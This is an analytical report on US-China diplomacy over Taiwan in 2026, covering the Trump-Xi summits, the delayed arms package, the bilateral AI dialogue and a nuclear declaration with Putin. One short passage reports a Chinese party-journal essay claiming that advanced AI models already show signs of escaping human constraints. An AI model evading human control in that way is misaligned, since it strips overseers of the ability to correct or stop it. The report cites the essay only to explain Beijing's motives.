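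There is no public evidence that Trump offered Xi a trade. He did not say what he wanted for the package, although Mistreanu notes that he wanted China to import more from the United States and pressure Iran. Wen-Ti Sung of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggested to Mistreanu that this might be another case of Trump's "transactional rhetoric being turned up to the max", and that the substance would matter more. Trump may also have meant the package as a threat, in which case he would have to be ready to approve the sale if China disappointed him. By August some observers thought he might be "miscalculating" if he tried to use the package to pressure Beijing, according to The Star's *US hawks push Trump on multibillion-dollar Taiwan arms deal* (2026).

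### Trump's words and official wording in May

Before the summit, many observers expected Xi to ask Trump to "oppose" Taiwan independence. Chatham House's *Trump’s approach to Taiwan could jeopardize its future* (2026) called such a shift potentially "disastrous" for Taiwan and for the American position in the region. Trump did not make the shift, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio told NBC News in Beijing that American policy was "unchanged as of today and as of the meeting that we had here today", according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi summit in Beijing* (2026).

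Trump said that Xi also asked him directly whether the United States would defend Taiwan, and that he replied that he did not talk about that. That reply was consistent with the established American position of leaving the question open.

Trump was less careful about Taiwan's politics, telling Baier that Taiwan had "somebody there now that wants to go independent" and that people who sought independence "want to get into a war", counting on American support. He was probably referring to President Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing calls a "Taiwan independence diehard", so his description was close to Xi's own. Trump also said he would like every chipmaker in Taiwan to move to America because the island was in "a heated situation". Three weeks earlier, Wu had named the same industry as a reason to feel safe.

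None of this changed the official wording that the United States "does not support" Taiwan independence. The Foreign Policy Research Institute noted in July that Trump had made no public commitment to curtail arms sales and had struck no grand bargain with Xi. It called the result an "unstrategic ambiguity" in American commitments and advised against reading too much into passing events. That advice seems sensible for any single remark, but an ally of Taiwan who heard only the president, and never his officials, would have concluded in May that Washington blamed Taipei at least as much as Beijing.

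### Taipei's reply and the June testimony

Taiwan's government answered Trump without contradicting him. On 16 May, Presidential Office spokeswoman Karen Kuo said that American policy had not changed, thanked Trump for his support, and said that arms sales were stipulated by law. The next day Lai called American arms sales "the most important deterrent" of regional conflict, according to Fortune's *Taiwan’s president says the U.S. arms sales that Trump called a bargaining* (2026). He also said that Taiwan would "never be sacrificed or traded". DW reported that Chen Ming-chi, a deputy foreign minister, declined to discuss the second package because Washington had not made it public.

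After Woodside and Lima, Taiwanese officials could thank Biden for particular sentences in his readouts. Trump gave them very little to quote, so they cited the Taiwan Relations Act and his subordinates' statements. They did use one remark he made to reporters on the plane, just after discussing the sale with Xi, that he had to speak to the person "running Taiwan" before deciding. A senior Taiwanese security official interpreted this generously, telling Reuters that it made the sale a matter between Washington and Taipei and that "the party with whom arms sales are to be discussed is Taiwan, not Beijing", according to NTD's *President Lai Says Taiwan Strait ‘Will Never Be Sacrificed or Traded’*.

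No sitting American president is known to have spoken to a Taiwanese president since 1979, so a call from Trump would have been a considerable gain for Lai. On 5 June a reporter asked Trump whether he still planned one, and he said, "I'll always talk to him." He said of the arms sale, "We're looking at that," according to the Taipei Times' *Washington still considering arms sale, Trump says* (2026).

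Officials in Taipei said their normal channels were working. Foreign minister Lin Chia-lung said the Americans had briefed Taiwan after the summit, according to TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Officials Push Back on US Ties After Trump-Xi Summit*. In June, Taiwan's representative in Washington, Alexander Yui, said he expected the arms package to move ahead, as Dang (2026) reported in *Taipei envoy sees US$14 billion arms package moving ahead under Trump*. An envoy lobbying for a sale is unlikely to predict its failure, so this is weak evidence of what he believed.

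On 25 June Michael DeSombre of the State Department testified to the House that the Six Assurances, including the one about arms sales, still stood. Sim presents this as an attempt to reassure Taiwan after Trump dismissed the Assurances the month before. The testimony restored the official position and gave Taipei and its friends in Congress a statement on the record to hold the administration to. But Trump had not taken back his own words, and DeSombre offered no date for the arms package, which was the largest ever proposed for Taiwan and was still unapproved.

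Michael McCaul, a senior Republican congressman, said on 4 August that Trump would soon send the package to Congress and that ties with Beijing would not affect arms sales, according to Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress* (2026). Trump had still not sent it when Xi arrived in Washington seven weeks later.

### Production limits and the Iran war

The delay may be unrelated to Xi. American factories cannot make some weapons fast enough, and the United States has been using its own stocks in a war with Iran.

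Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, told a Senate subcommittee on 21 May that the administration had paused arms sales to Taiwan to make sure it had enough munitions for the Iran operation, and added, "which we have plenty". He said sales would resume "when the administration deems necessary" and that the decision belonged to Rubio and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. According to *Taiwan says it has not been told by US of arms sales* (Blanchard and Lee, 2026), the Presidential Office and the defence ministry in Taipei said they had received no notice of any delay. Cao had therefore announced the pause, whatever its true reason, before Washington told Taiwan.

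American weapons are in fact in short supply. Taiwan ordered 66 F-16V fighter jets that were due by 2024, but after delays from the pandemic and production-line problems, the first two arrived only in October 2026 and three more in November. The order is part of a backlog of undelivered American weapons worth almost $30 billion, some of which predates Trump's presidency. Kuo Yu-jen, who directs Taiwan's Institute for National Policy Research, pointed out that the December package includes HIMARS rockets, which American forces are firing in Iran. "I don't think this is a political issue," he told ABC News.

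Kuo's argument works well for deliveries, but the stalled package is still waiting for approval, which comes earlier and doesn't draw on American stocks that year. Approval lets Taiwan sign contracts and join the queue, so a long queue is, if anything, a reason for Taiwan to want approval sooner. Su Tzu-yun, a military analyst at a Taiwanese government think tank, told AFP that production, delivery and training all take time and that Taiwan was "racing against time".

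Shortages could still make officials reluctant to promise particular weapons, most obviously Patriot missiles, because a war against an enemy with many missiles uses up interceptors quickly. The same worry seems less likely to delay the sale of a radar or a command system.

The dates also fit the Iran explanation poorly. Trump told Baier in mid-May that the war had lasted two and a half months, so it began around the start of March. Lawmakers had approved the package in January, so it had already waited some weeks when the war began. A wait of that length could be ordinary bureaucracy, but Bloomberg reported that pressure from Xi was behind the early delay. The Associated Press later wrote that Washington had paused the deal after the May summit, although its own reporter had said in May that the package had been held up for months.

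Until May, uncertainty over how Taiwan would pay was another reason to wait. After months of argument, Taiwan's parliament passed a $25 billion spending bill that month, which is expected to fund the air-defence system. Trump still did not submit the package.

The strongest evidence is Trump's own explanation. When asked about the sale, which needed his approval, he talked about China and did not mention a shortage. He often exaggerates how shrewd he is, and may have done so here. Even so, production limits probably explain most of the late deliveries but only a small part of why the sale has not been approved. Splitting the package may soon provide a better test. In October, eNCA reported, an American official said that the chances of dividing it into smaller parts "have gone way up". If Trump approved the radar and held back the missiles, the shortage would look like a real constraint.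 Some Taiwanese officials have said they do not mind whether the weapons come in one package or several.

### The Washington summit, September 2026

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Beijing had reportedly threatened to cancel the visit. Such a threat can delay an arms sale without any agreement between the two governments, because a president who wants the summit has a reason to hold off on the sale until it is over. If another summit follows, he has the same reason to wait again.

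Taiwan was less prominent in September than in May, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund had predicted in *At Trump-Xi meeting, Taiwan will be on back burner* (Chalfant, 2026). Trump and Xi did not respond when reporters asked on 24 September whether they had discussed it. After Xi left, Trump said, "We didn't spend a lot of time talking about Taiwan," and added, without stating his view, that Xi "understands very much how I feel".

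Xi used the meeting to press again for the word "opposes". He told Trump that he hoped the United States would adhere to the "correct position" of opposing Taiwan independence, according to AsiaOne's *Arming Taiwan an important US interest, Taipei official says after Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Asking the United States to adhere to this position implies that it already holds it, so an American president who doesn't respond appears to accept the claim, and Beijing can then quote its own account of the meeting.

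This time an American official did answer, though not Trump himself. David Perdue, the ambassador to China, told CNBC the next day that Trump had not changed Taiwan policy, including on the Taiwan Relations Act. "We don't support independence," he said, and he thought Xi had "gotten that message". According to China, Trump would use the same wording with Xi in Shenzhen in November.

#### The fact sheet

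Late on 25 September the White House published its summary of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It covered two new boards for trade and investment, a proposal for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and a shared view that Iran must not have nuclear weapons, according to Newtalk's *白宮發布川習會事實清單 聚焦美中經貿進展、未提台灣* (2026). It did not mention Taiwan, although the Chinese foreign ministry's readout did, as Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026) noted.

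The White House had also left Taiwan out of its May fact sheet, so the omission was becoming a pattern. It may not have been a concession, since Trump's fact sheets advertise deals, mostly economic ones, and he had none on Taiwan. But Biden's readout from Lima had named the Six Assurances. Without a similar American text, the only official written account of what Trump and Xi said about Taiwan was China's. Taipei also had no new wording to hold the next president to, though officials there may have preferred silence to a sentence drafted in haste and cleared with Beijing.

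Taipei objected more strongly to a line in the fact sheet recalling that "the United States and China were allies in World War II". America's wartime ally was the Republic of China, whose government moved to Taiwan in 1949, the year the People's Republic was founded. Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council had already corrected Xi on this point after the state dinner. Chew (2026), in *Trump and Xi didn’t ‘talk much’ about Taiwan*, reports that Wu then accused China of trying to replace the Republic of China's role in the war, and called this "something we should feel very sad about".

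The complaint bears on Taiwan's status because Beijing bases its claim to the island partly on the wartime settlement, in which Japan gave it up. If the People's Republic was the wartime ally, it can more easily present itself as the country to which Japan surrendered Taiwan. The American sentence does not go that far, since "China" can mean either government, and a White House official may have thought the line harmless. Still, although it did not involve the verb that everyone was watching, it is the clearest case in 2026 of Washington adopting a phrase that suits Beijing.

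#### Taiwan's verdict

Taiwan's foreign ministry rejected Xi's remarks on 25 September and accused Beijing of "distorting facts", according to Focus Taiwan's *MOFA rejects Xi remarks on Taiwan during U.S. visit* (2026). The next day Wu asked whether concessions on Taiwan would serve American interests, which he said included continued arms sales and Taiwan's semiconductor industry. He said his government had been in "continuous communication" with Washington about the summit.

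Focus Taiwan reported on 27 September that he had concluded the summit brought no change in American policy, despite Beijing's push for the word "opposes". In April he had feared that Trump would concede something on Taiwan, but Trump had not done so on wording. Wang Hung-jen, a political scientist at National Cheng Kung University in Taiwan, also thought the outcome was better than expected. Xi had apparently not raised arms sales directly, and Wang said that "many things we thought would be very bad didn't happen".

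Wu was more guarded about weapons than about declared policy. When reporters asked whether Trump might delay the package further, he said that guarantees "would be best", but that for now his government could only prepare, communicate and make requests as much as possible. Two days later the defence minister, Wellington Koo, said that the Americans had assured him their policy was unchanged and that Taiwan had received no notice of changes to existing sales, according to ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026). The stalled package was not an existing sale, so his statement did not settle whether it would be delayed further.

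Other cooperation continued. Over the summer the American Institute in Taiwan published a photograph of joint patrols by the US and Taiwanese coast guards, which Washington does not usually acknowledge. Trump's remarks had frightened officials and analysts more than the public. Polling by a government-funded institute in Taipei found attitudes to the United States about the same as in previous years, with roughly half of respondents expecting American troops to help if China invaded.

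In September, analysts expected the arms sale to wait because Trump and Xi were due to meet twice more before the end of the year (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings*, 2026). Ma Chun-wei of Tamkang University thought that both sides would put Taiwan aside until then, and that further arms sales were "inevitable". The first meeting took place in Shenzhen in November, and the package was still unapproved days beforehand. The second may follow at the G20 summit in Miami. After that, Trump will have no more summits planned for 2026, so it would be much harder to explain a further delay as a way to protect one.

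## The AI and nuclear talks of 2026, and whether Taiwan is part of the price

Four days before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump at the White House in September 2026, American and Chinese officials opened a dialogue on AI. In November Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin, the Russian president, promised a dialogue on nuclear risk. Trump had still not approved the arms package for Taiwan. A Taiwanese official could reasonably wonder whether the talks and the delay were connected, though neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly described them as parts of one bargain.

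### The 2026 AI dialogue

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, leads the AI talks for Washington, alongside the trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Their counterpart is He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles China's trade talks with the United States. They first discussed AI on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters, during about eight hours of talks that also covered trade, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026).

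Bessent's aims were fairly modest. A few days earlier he had said that Washington was open to discussing "shared risks" and ways of "avoiding bifurcation of our two systems" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). He expected the talks to cover both closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. After the session he said the United States had proposed a mechanism for each government to notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. He also said the two sides had agreed to meet again. eNCA does not report that China accepted the mechanism, and China's state news agency said only that officials had discussed "issues related to AI".

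The presidents had backed the talks. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication on AI risks among the results of their May and September summits. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) credits the September summit with launching the dialogue, although the officials had met before it.

According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry called the New York session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, which was then in its eighth round. Holding the AI talks there probably makes a direct bargain over Taiwan less likely, because Bessent and He negotiate over tariffs, purchases and rare earths. If He wanted something in return for cooperation on AI, the obvious request would be access to American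 chips, since Bessent, as Treasury secretary, does not decide arms sales to Taiwan. Trump and Xi can still link any subjects they like, including AI and Taiwan.

The arrangement also exposes the AI talks to trade disputes. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapsed, the AI dialogue could stop for reasons unrelated to Taiwan.

On 28 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was willing to keep talking through the dialogue. He called it integral to a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Arms-control specialists normally use "strategic stability" for a situation where neither side gains by striking first. Beijing now uses it for the whole relationship it wants with Washington, including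 over Taiwan.

### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". He then turned to Taiwan, saying the American side should "keep doing the right thing" and avoid major setbacks in relations. Trump called for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence", and said that the United States does not support Taiwan independence. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship of "strategic stability".

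Xi's remark about AI was broader than the 2024 statement on human control, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But both presidents had affirmed the 2024 statement, while the remark was Xi's own recommendation.

On Taiwan, Xi was less specific than he had been in September, when he asked Washington to adhere to "opposing" independence. AsiaOne's *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026) notes that the Chinese readout did not elaborate on "right thing" or mention arms sales. The headline leaves out the word "keep", which makes Xi sound more critical than he was. In Xinhua's English version, he implied that Trump was already doing the right thing. Xi may well have been satisfied, since Trump had not approved the arms package.

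Chen Guiqing, a researcher at a state institute in Beijing, explained the phrase two days later in Xinhua's *One-China principle unshakable, DPP's "Taiwan independence" attempts doomed to fail* (2026). He said Washington should stop playing the "Taiwan card" and sending "wrong signals" to supporters of independence. Those terms could cover arms sales, visits by officials or almost anything else Beijing objects to.

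The American accounts are less detailed and focus on other subjects. Ng reports that Trump's opening remarks covered oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, Iran's nuclear programme, the trade balance and what Xi could do for American farmers. Trump also said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). This supports the Chinese account on one point, that the two men discussed AI, but it doesn't explain what Trump meant by cooperating on "super intelligence", a term for AI far more capable than people. He mentioned it alongside farm products and energy, both of which America sells to China, so he may have been thinking of commerce as much as safety.

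The report that Trump used the words "does not support" also comes from the Chinese side. Two weeks later, Zhu (2026) wrote in *Takeaways from the 2026 APEC Shenzhen Summit* that Trump had "reportedly" reaffirmed the policy. The report is believable, because someone in Beijing making it up would surely have chosen the stronger verb "opposes". Ni Yongjie, who directs an institute of Taiwan studies in Shanghai, told Xinhua that Trump had never before said this publicly at a meeting of the two heads of state. If Ni is right, Beijing gained something like what it got from Clinton in 1998.

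### Reactions in Taiwan

Hours before the Chinese readout appeared, Taiwan's government said the island was not the focus of the Shenzhen talks, Outlook India reported. The next day Chiu Chui-cheng, head of the Mainland Affairs Council, said that the reports of Trump's statement were "not fact" according to initial checks, and that the Americans should explain what had been said. His denial is puzzling, since "does not support" is the wording Taipei wants Washington to keep. He may have been disputing that Trump said it at the meeting, or objecting to Beijing presenting it as news. Chiu's quotation comes from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper hostile to his government, so context may be missing.

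The same newspaper collected reactions from Taiwan's parties:

- Lin Chu-yin, a legislator from the ruling DPP, said that her party favoured exchanges with China on equal and dignified terms and never set out to create conflict.
- Hsiao Hsu-tsen, a vice-chair of the opposition KMT, called Trump's words a serious warning to the DPP and said Washington and Beijing both rejected independence.
- Ma Wen-chun, a KMT legislator, acknowledged that Americans had used the formula before, but thought Trump had now shown that cooperation with China mattered more to him than Taiwan did.

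Chang Kuo-cheng, a professor at Taipei Medical University, worried less about the wording than about the risk that American security support would gradually become hollow. He pointed to the delayed arms sales and the obstacles to President Lai Ching-te's travel through the United States. None of the reactions in the article concerned AI.

Taiwanese media had to rely on Beijing's version of the conversation. *APEC台灣成焦點* (2026), a report by the Chinese-language broadcaster 東森美洲電視, attributed Trump's line to Xinhua in its headline and quoted a clause missing from Xinhua's English text. In the Chinese version, Trump follows his call for cooperation on superintelligence with a call to handle each side's concerns fairly. Beijing could count Taiwan among its concerns, but Trump could equally have meant trade issues such as soybeans.

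Stan Shih, the founder of the computer maker Acer, represented Taiwan at APEC in Shenzhen and shook hands with Trump. Vincent Chao, a deputy head of Taiwan's National Security Council, went with him, which AsiaOne calls a rare trip to China for such a senior official. Neither took part in the meeting between Trump and Xi.

### The declaration with Putin

Later on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin issued a short joint declaration. Its four points, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), cover reforming the United Nations, producing more fuel, protecting state officials from international courts, and nuclear weapons. The three presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

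Croucher (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the sentence on nuclear war goes back to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. The promise of a three-way dialogue is new, but the declaration sets no date or agenda for it. Reuters reported that the presidents announced no negotiations on reducing their arsenals, which Trump has sought since his first term. China has always refused such negotiations, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, promised only that the three countries would stay in touch at working level.

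The declaration mentions neither Taiwan nor AI, and it contains no promise about the first use of nuclear weapons. Taipei would have more at stake if the dialogue began and China raised its no-first-use proposal there.

Some observers had feared a repeat of Yalta, the February 1945 conference where American, British and Soviet leaders settled questions about other countries in their absence. The comparison has a particular meaning for Taiwan because at Yalta Franklin Roosevelt promised Joseph Stalin rights in Manchuria without first asking the Republic of China, whose territory it was. Zhu thinks that people who worried that Trump would use the Shenzhen meeting to sell out American allies "must now feel relieved". Croucher thinks the declaration too empty to count as a division of spheres of influence.

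Jonathan Eyal, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, was gloomier, saying of the declaration's passage on international courts, "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." Taiwan was lucky that the declaration contained so little, but it showed that Trump was willing to sign a text with Xi and Putin on subjects that concern many absent governments.

### Raised together or traded

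The Chinese readout from Shenzhen puts Xi's remarks on AI and Taiwan next to each other, but that is weak evidence that either government was trading one for the other. Readouts of this kind go through the relationship subject by subject. Xi's remarks on drugs, illegal migration and online fraud come just before, and nobody suggests that he was offering to act on those problems in return for Taiwan.

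Neither the US nor China has made a statement in 2026 tying Taiwan to AI, which would be evidence of a trade. By contrast, China openly tied nuclear talks to US arms sales to Taiwan in July 2024, and Kissinger told Nixon in 1971 that he had linked Taiwan to Indochina.

Beijing's use of "strategic stability" is more suggestive than the order of a readout. On 25 September Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council accused Beijing of trying to link Taiwan to strategic stability, and said that stability between the United States and China was no excuse for annexing the island, Newtalk reported. The council did not mention AI, but three days later Guo described the AI dialogue as part of strategic stability. In November Chen warned that if Washington failed to do the right thing on Taiwan, it would affect the two countries' efforts to build strategic stability. Together, these statements would let Beijing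 suspend the AI dialogue over an arms sale and say it had given notice. That is an inference from three separate statements, one of them by a scholar, and Beijing has not made the threat.

Taiwanese officials have alleged a different trade. In late September Newtalk reported the Mainland Affairs Council's assessment that Xi wanted to exchange Iran for Taiwan. Shen Yu-chung, a deputy head of the council, said that Trump had not accepted. Ambassador Perdue had already said that Iran was a separate issue and that Washington would not link it to its commitments to Taiwan, according to Newtalk. The council seems willing to speak up when it suspects a bargain, so its silence about an AI bargain is mildly reassuring. But Shen also had a political reason to stress that Trump had not accepted. On the same day he dismissed talk of America abandoning Taiwan as Chinese psychological warfare, according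 to the broadcaster SETN.

Washington would make a concession on Taiwan in exchange for an agreement on AI or nuclear weapons only if it wanted the agreement badly and Beijing refused to sign without the concession. For the exchange to happen, Trump and Xi would also have to be able to deliver what they promised, and Taipei would have to be unable to stop them.

### Does Washington want an agreement badly enough?

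So far, the AI talks probably don't involve US concessions on Taiwan. Curi and Caputo report that the Trump administration has "flatly rejected" appeals from the industry to slow AI development because it sees itself in a fierce race with China. A government that believes it is ahead has little reason to make concessions to its rival in return for restraint. In New York, Bessent asked for a way to exchange warnings, which would be useful but hardly worth a change in Taiwan policy.

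The administration has also been willing to annoy Beijing over AI. Shortly before Trump left for Asia, it moved ahead with a rule to stop Chinese firms from getting advanced AI chips through data centres in third countries. *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), an analysis by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, lists the new chip restrictions among the likely tests of the truce. If Trump were desperate for Chinese cooperation on AI, he would presumably have delayed the rule, as he has delayed the arms package.

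AI company chief executives have been calling for the United States and China to coordinate on safety standards. A serious accident with an AI system might persuade Trump within days that he needed Xi's help, and his negotiating position would then be much weaker. Taiwan's exposure therefore depends partly on whether Washington can get basic arrangements, such as the notification mechanism, while they still require few concessions.

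Trump's interest in nuclear weapons is older and more personal. He has wanted a three-way treaty since his first term, and he opened the Shenzhen meeting by telling Xi and Putin that giving up nuclear weapons was "not an easy thing to do". His party had just lost control of Congress, and analysts told Reuters that he had come to improve his standing. He might therefore make large concessions for a historic treaty.

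### Would Beijing insist on Taiwan?

Beijing has been inconsistent about tying arms control to Taiwan. It suspended nuclear talks in July 2024 over US arms sales to the island, but that November it accepted the statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons without any visible US concession on Taiwan.

In 2026, China began the AI dialogue even though Washington would not say that it "opposes" Taiwanese independence, wording that Beijing sought "to no avail", in Zhu's words. Xi then signed a promise of nuclear talks that did not mention Taiwan. Both steps could be further evidence that Taiwan can be kept out of such talks, but Trump was holding back the largest arms package ever proposed for the island throughout this period. Xi may have regarded that delay as a sufficient concession, without either man needing to say so.

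A better test will come if Trump approves the package. China kept the trade truce after the December 2025 sale. If it also continued the AI dialogue after this larger one, that would be good evidence that it does not demand concessions on Taiwan in exchange for talking about AI.

Beijing may want the AI talks because it is worried about AI itself. In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. The party has spent decades working to keep China under its control, so it has an obvious reason to worry about AI that escapes control. If its leaders share the essay's view, they would not need a concession on Taiwan to discuss these risks.

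Chinese officials have not been consistent about the danger of AI. In September the foreign ministry resisted American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering". Even if Xi sincerely fears losing control of AI, he could still expect Washington to give something in return for his help, particularly if he thinks Trump is more frightened than he is. Governments sometimes withhold cooperation that they need themselves. Beijing cut off high-level military talks in 2022, although military hotlines protect Chinese sailors and pilots as well as American ones.

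Nuclear reductions face a different obstacle. China says it will not join them because its arsenal is too small, and a concession on Taiwan would not change the arsenal's size. Even a president willing to sacrifice Taiwan might therefore get only the dialogue that Xi has already promised him.

### Could Trump and Xi deliver?

Trump could change the wording immediately by saying "opposes" once, in public or to Chinese officials. The September fact sheet's line about wartime allies may already be an example of such a change. According to Yam News, Liang Wen-chieh, a deputy head of the Mainland Affairs Council, said on 1 October that the Americans would not have written the line for no reason. He thought that they had taken it from somewhere or that Beijing had wanted them to say it, and his council was looking into it.

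Delaying arms sales is almost as easy, since Trump only has to hold up the paperwork. Ending them for good would be much harder, because the Taiwan Relations Act would still be law and Democrats won control of the Congress that takes office in January 2027. Zhu expects this to make major concessions on Taiwan more difficult, and thinks domestic pressure may lead Trump to approve new sales.

Xi would understand that the next American president could reverse whatever Trump gave him. Trump would struggle to rely on any Chinese promise about AI, because American satellites can count missile silos but cannot show what a Chinese company is training in a data centre, or whether Beijing has kept quiet about an incident it had agreed to report. Neither president should give up much for a promise he cannot check or rely on, so a large exchange is unlikely. A small one, such as a few months' delay to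 an arms sale in return for another round of talks, is quite feasible.

### Could Taipei stop it?

Taiwan has no veto over American policy, and it is least able to prevent small concessions. Ending arms sales would require a public fight, which would give Taiwan's supporters in Congress time to organise. But a sentence spoken at a summit takes effect before anyone in Taipei hears about it. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Chiu was still asking the Americans to explain.

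Taiwan could lose something even if Trump and Xi make no bargain. American officials who want the next session of the AI dialogue to go well might advise Trump to wait another month before sending the arms package to Congress. They could do this without Beijing asking, and could honestly deny having traded anything. Regular talks on AI and nuclear risk would add more occasions for such delays to a calendar already full of summits. This seems a more realistic danger for Taiwan than a secret agreement, and harder to prove.

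### Charles Glaser's "grand bargain"

The best-known scholarly case for giving up Taiwan in exchange for something larger, though not one involving AI, is *A U.S.-China Grand Bargain?*, published in the journal International Security in 2015. In it, the American political scientist Charles Glaser proposed that the United States end its commitment to defend Taiwan against Chinese attack. In return, China would peacefully settle its disputes in the South China and East China Seas and officially accept a long-term American military role in East Asia.

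Glaser thought Taiwan was the dispute most likely to draw the United States and China into a war, possibly a nuclear one. He also thought that American preparations to defend the island made Beijing feel less secure and so intensified a wider military competition. But he saw a risk in simply withdrawing, because a China that wanted to dominate the region could take Taiwan and then demand more. He therefore proposed asking Beijing for concessions that a government with such ambitions would be reluctant to make. If Beijing agreed, Washington would learn that China's aims were probably limited. Glaser accepted that the people of Taiwan would suffer real harm, but judged that avoiding a great-power war could justify it.

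Critics doubt that the bargain would have this effect. In the Washington Quarterly in 2011, Nancy Bernkopf Tucker and Bonnie Glaser argued that abandoning Taiwan, as some had proposed, would encourage Beijing to press for more and lead Japan and South Korea to doubt American promises to them. Also, if China resumed its pressure in the South China Sea after a few years, the United States could not get Taiwan back. And since Beijing considers the island its own, it may see no reason to offer anything in return.

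Replacing the maritime disputes with AI would weaken the bargain by Glaser's own standard. Other governments would find a secret training run much harder to detect than the actions of Chinese ships near a disputed reef. A promise to keep AI under human control would also reveal little about China's territorial aims, since the party has other reasons to want that control. And Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that American AI companies depend on, so a president who traded the island for AI safety might give Beijing a large advantage in AI.

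The exchanges people discussed after the September summit were more ordinary. One was the alleged offer on Iran. Another involved sales of soybeans and Boeing aircraft, though Newtalk reported an American scholar's assessment that Trump would not trade Taiwan for them.

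## How Taiwan tries to prevent a deal without it

Taiwan's government cannot attend a Trump–Xi summit, but it can try to learn what the two presidents said, win supporters in Washington who would object to a concession, and increase what America would lose by making one. In 2026 it relied mainly on briefings, Congress, defence spending and its chip industry.

### Briefings before and after summits

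Before a summit, Taipei asks Washington for an assurance that nothing will change, and afterwards for an account of what happened. It has had more success afterwards. In April 2026 the White House would not tell Taiwanese officials what Trump and Xi would discuss in Beijing. But on 27 September, two days after Xi left Washington, deputy foreign minister Chen Ming-chi said his government had confirmed that US policy had not changed. He cited public statements by American officials and unofficial diplomatic channels between Taipei and Washington, according to Focus Taiwan's Japanese edition.

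The briefing mattered because the White House had published nothing about Taiwan. But the American officials who brief Taipei can pass on only what they know. Riley Walters of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said in the Taipei Times' *US recognizes Taiwan's value* (2026) that Trump and Xi would keep any understanding about Taiwan secret. The worry is reasonable, because Nixon kept his promises to Zhou from most of his own government.

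Taipei also has trouble reaching Trump directly. Foreign minister Lin Chia-lung went to Arizona in October 2026 to open a de facto consulate, and was in Texas in November, just before Trump left for Shenzhen. Lin's ministry would not say why he was there, though he posted a picture with a Texas congresswoman, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan foreign minister makes second US trip in space of two months* (2026). President Lai Ching-te has not visited the United States during Trump's second term. Trump said in early June that he would talk to Lai, but two weeks later Razdan (2026), in *No call with Taiwan, no new arms sales*, found no sign that he was about to call.

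US briefings have let Taipei respond quickly and calm its public, but there is no public evidence that any briefing has changed what a US president said to Xi. The most useful was probably the Biden administration's briefing on Xi's request that Washington say it "opposes" Taiwan independence, because Taiwanese officials learned what Beijing was asking for as well as what Washington had decided.

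### Courting Congress

Both of Taiwan's main parties seek support in Congress. In June 2026 Han Kuo-yu, the speaker of Taiwan's parliament and a member of the opposition KMT, led a delegation to Washington, where House members promised strong support, according to ABC News' *US Congress welcomes Taiwan's parliamentary leader to Washington* (2026). Democratic senators who met the group said Trump should stop delaying the arms package, the Central News Agency reported. A week earlier Lai had asked two visiting House members for closer cooperation on defence and technology, and for a law against double taxation, according to Focus Taiwan's *Lai meets U.S. lawmakers, seeks expanded defense and tech cooperation* (2026).

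After the September summit, Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and 20 other Democratic senators called American support for Taiwan's self-defence "non-negotiable". According to Newtalk, they wanted Trump to deliver the $14 billion package immediately, along with existing sales and $1.3 billion that Congress had provided. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, signed the statement. Less than two weeks after the summit, three House members were in Taipei for a four-day visit that included a meeting with Lai, according to Focus Taiwan's *Three U.S. House members visit Taiwan, to meet President Lai* (2026).

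None of this had gotten the arms package released by mid-November. Trump can easily ignore a statement signed only by Democrats, although it will carry more weight when their party takes control of Congress in January. For now, lawmakers have publicly shown Taiwan that some American politicians don't share Trump's view of arms sales as a bargaining chip. But some of these lawmakers also press Taiwan to spend more.

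### Defence spending

Trump has called on Taiwan to spend more on its defence, and Taipei has promised to reach 5 per cent of GDP, ABC News reported. Lai proposed a special defence budget of NT$1.25 trillion, about $40 billion, over eight years. The KMT and the smaller Taiwan People's Party (TPP), which together control parliament, blocked it and proposed paying only for certain American weapons.

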